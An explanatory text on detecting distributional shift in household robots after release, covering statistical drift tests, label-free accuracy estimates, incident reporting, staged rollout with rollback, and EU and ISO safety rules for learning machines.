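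A simulator can easily run 30,000 trials, but the results only show how the robot behaves around simulated cats. Developers would need real trials to find out whether it also avoids real ones. An unproven robot could injure a live animal, so they might use a moving soft toy instead. However, a toy may be easier or harder for the robot to detect than a cat.

### Comparing data across homes

After release, a manufacturer with thousands of robots can look for changes that would not be detectable from one robot's data. It can use a two-sample test, which compares a batch of recent inputs with a batch of older ones, whereas the detectors discussed earlier examine one input at a time. The test estimates how likely a difference as large as the one observed would be if both batches came from the same distribution.

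For a single quantity such as brightness, engineers can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_0(t)$ be the share of reference images with brightness of at most $t$, and $F^*(t)$ the same share among recent images. The test uses the largest gap between them:

$$D=\sup_t\big|F_0(t)-F^*(t)\big|.$$

With 1,000 independent images in each batch and no real change, $D$ exceeds 0.06 only about 5% of the time. If the robots have started working in the evening, the recent images will be darker and $D$ may be far larger. The images should come from different homes or different days, because a thousand frames from one minute of video provide little more information than one frame.

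Images contain too many numbers to compare directly, so engineers can train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. They then test it on images it hasn't seen, half of them old and half new. If nothing had changed, the classifier would be unlikely to label more than about 53% of 1,000 such images correctly.

Manufacturers can also track how often their robots use each label. For example, if the robots mistook cats for rugs, the share of objects labelled "rug" might rise from 10% in one batch to 12% in a later one. With 5,000 independent objects in each batch, that rise would be more than three times the usual sampling error, so the manufacturer would probably notice it even if no robot had a label for cats.

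### Shifts that two-sample tests miss

A rare change is easy to miss in pooled data. Suppose one of 10,000 homes gets a tortoise, and it appears in 1% of that home's images. If all homes send equal numbers of images, the tortoise appears in one image per million. A sample of 5,000 images would almost certainly not include it.

Testing each home separately would make the tortoise easier to find, but 10,000 tests a day at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 500 false alarms a day. Dividing the 5% threshold by 10,000 would cut this to one every 20 days, but the tests would then detect only the largest changes.

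The tests also miss concept shift if the images stay the same, such as when a family starts using an old towel as the dog's bed. They may also miss a change in friction until the robot starts to slip.

Harmless changes can set off monitoring alarms. New curtains may change every image from a living room without making the robot any worse at cleaning it. With millions of images, even a trivial difference will pass the alarm threshold, so the manufacturer needs to measure whether the robots are making more mistakes.

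### Estimating accuracy without labels

The cheapest estimate is the average confidence on $m$ recent images:

$$\hat A=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_k p_k(x_i).$$

If a model is well calibrated on the new data, its average confidence equals its accuracy, apart from sampling error. But distributional shift often makes calibration worse. Someone judging Qwen2-VL-2B by its average confidence would have thought it was doing well on Ferdous's darkest photographs, where most of its answers were wrong.

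Another method compares two models. Whenever they give different labels to an image, at least one must be wrong. If they disagree on a share $\delta$ of images, and their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, then

$$e_1+e_2\ge\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\ge\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

Under any shift, the average error of a set of networks is at least half their disagreement rate, as long as each image has a single right answer. Calculating this minimum requires no labels. The 50 networks trained by D'Amour and colleagues had disagreement rates of about 25% on ImageNet and 51% on ObjectNet, so their average error was at least 12.5% on ImageNet and 25.5% on ObjectNet.

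The doubling is a clear warning that something has changed. But the networks' actual error on ObjectNet was about 74%, nearly three times the minimum, because two models are often wrong on the same image. If both classify the cat as a rug, they agree, and the method misses the error.

People can fill some of these gaps by labelling a small random sample of recordings. The rule of three applies here too, so 300 correct answers without an error support an error rate below 1% for the homes in the sample. A stranger who sees a picture of the towel won't know that it has become the dog's bed, so the manufacturer has to ask the owner about things specific to the household.

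### Incident reports

Reports from owners can reveal failures that no monitor was designed to detect, but they arrive late, and many failures are never reported. If owners report one in ten incidents, five reports of a robot washing a pet mean that there were about 50. A fall in reports may mean that the robots have improved or that owners have stopped using them.

A useful incident report would include the software version, the camera images from before the accident and what the robot was trying to do. Engineers could then tell whether the robot misidentified a cat, had a loose camera or used a faulty lookup table. Near misses, such as when an owner pulls the cat away in time, belong in the reports too, because they involve the same faults and may be much more common than accidents.

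### Staged release and rollback

A new version of the software can bring new failures, so a manufacturer can send it to a few homes first. A release might go as follows:

1. The company runs the new version in its own test homes.
2. It installs the version in 100 customers' homes, including some with pets, while remote operators watch.
3. It compares accidents, near misses and requests for help with those in similar homes that still have the old version.
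4. If the new version does no worse, the company moves to 1,000 homes, and then to all of them.

The comparison group, which keeps the old software, matters because homes may change during the release. If both groups start failing in December, a seasonal change such as Christmas trees is a more likely cause than the new software.

If each of the 100 homes has 20 pet encounters a day, the first group produces 30,000 encounters in 15 days, but they involve the same hundred or so pets. If the robot either always or never recognises a particular pet, 100 homes without a failure show only that it fails in fewer than about 3% of homes. Operators should watch the robots during this period because they are being tested on customers' pets. Two weeks of use in June also won't show how the robot performs on winter evenings.

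Rollback means reinstalling the previous version when the new one does worse. To make this possible, the company has to keep the old model together with its alarm thresholds and make sure the old version can still read maps saved by the new one. The robot also shouldn't switch versions during a task that is dangerous to interrupt, such as carrying a hot pan.

Rolling back an update fixes faults that the update introduced. It doesn't help when the home has changed, such as when the household gets a puppy, because the old version wasn't trained for that change either. In that case the company can tighten the robot's operating limits until it has better software, for example by switching off washing in homes with a puppy.

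### Standards

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for household robots. The 2014 edition covered "personal care robots", according to *Robotics*, a page from DIN, the German standards body. A revision covers service robots in homes and businesses, but not industrial or medical robots. In June 2026 the revision was still a final draft awaiting approval.

ISO's one-paragraph summary of the revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, describes it as dealing with physical contact between people and robots and the reliability of safety functions. The summary doesn't mention animals or machine learning, but the full standard may cover more.

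### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment, so it probably doesn't cover most robot vacuums. It is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry is a household appliance, and the regulation doesn't define the term.

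An autonomous mobile machine covered by the regulation must work in an enclosed, protected zone, or carry devices to detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle" nearby that could create a risk, or both. An enclosed zone is impractical in a living room, so a household robot would need the detection devices.

The rule protects cats better than hedgehogs because cats are domestic animals and hedgehogs are not. Domestic animals also include farm animals, according to a recital in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1230*. A mower would have to detect a hedgehog only if it were an obstacle that endangered people, domestic animals or the mower's own safe operation.

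A cleaning robot could also detect the cat as an obstacle but label it a rug and wash it. The detection rule alone doesn't make clear whether such a robot complies, but the manufacturer must also assess and reduce the risks of the washing.

Under the rules for remote control, a lost wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and remote-controlled mobile machines must stop automatically if a validation signal doesn't arrive in time. Stopping may itself be dangerous for a two-legged robot, such as the humanoid in Beijing, because the robot could fall on somebody.

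### Learned behaviour in the law

Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, treats robot autonomy and self-evolving behaviour as central additions to the older machinery rules. The European Union puts machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" in its stricter assessment category only if they perform a safety function. This could include a network that detects people so that the robot's arm can stop, but probably not one that chooses how to scrub a pan.

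The regulation also leaves "self-evolving" undefined. The term seems to cover a robot that keeps learning in its owner's home, but it may not cover one whose policy the manufacturer trained once and then froze. A frozen policy can still fail under distributional shift, and it will repeat the same mistake until someone replaces the policy.

Where the rules do apply, the robot must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must not change its own settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while learning. This seems to forbid self-training that leads a safety system to mistake cats for rugs. The robot must also record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. The data serve only to show national authorities that the robot complies, so an owner couldn't use this rule to demand them after an accident.

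The law on AI in machines changed again on 27 July, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. Manufacturers had faced two overlapping sets of rules, one for machines and one for high-risk AI. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to add the main technical requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

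According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's duties on data, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. These duties would be well suited to distributional shift, because some faults appear only in customers' homes. But EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

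The Omnibus describes a safety function as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to "persons or property", so a detector designed only to protect a cat would qualify only if the cat counts as property. It also excludes AI meant solely for convenience or automation, which could cover most of a cleaning robot's software.

A lawyer writing for Mondaq finds "no coherent US regulatory framework" for home humanoids, so injured people would have to rely on product liability. The lawyer considers failure to warn the most promising claim for now, for example if a company didn't explain that its robot cannot reliably tell a child from an adult. A written list of operating limits would be directly relevant to such a case because it shows what the manufacturer knew its robot could not do.
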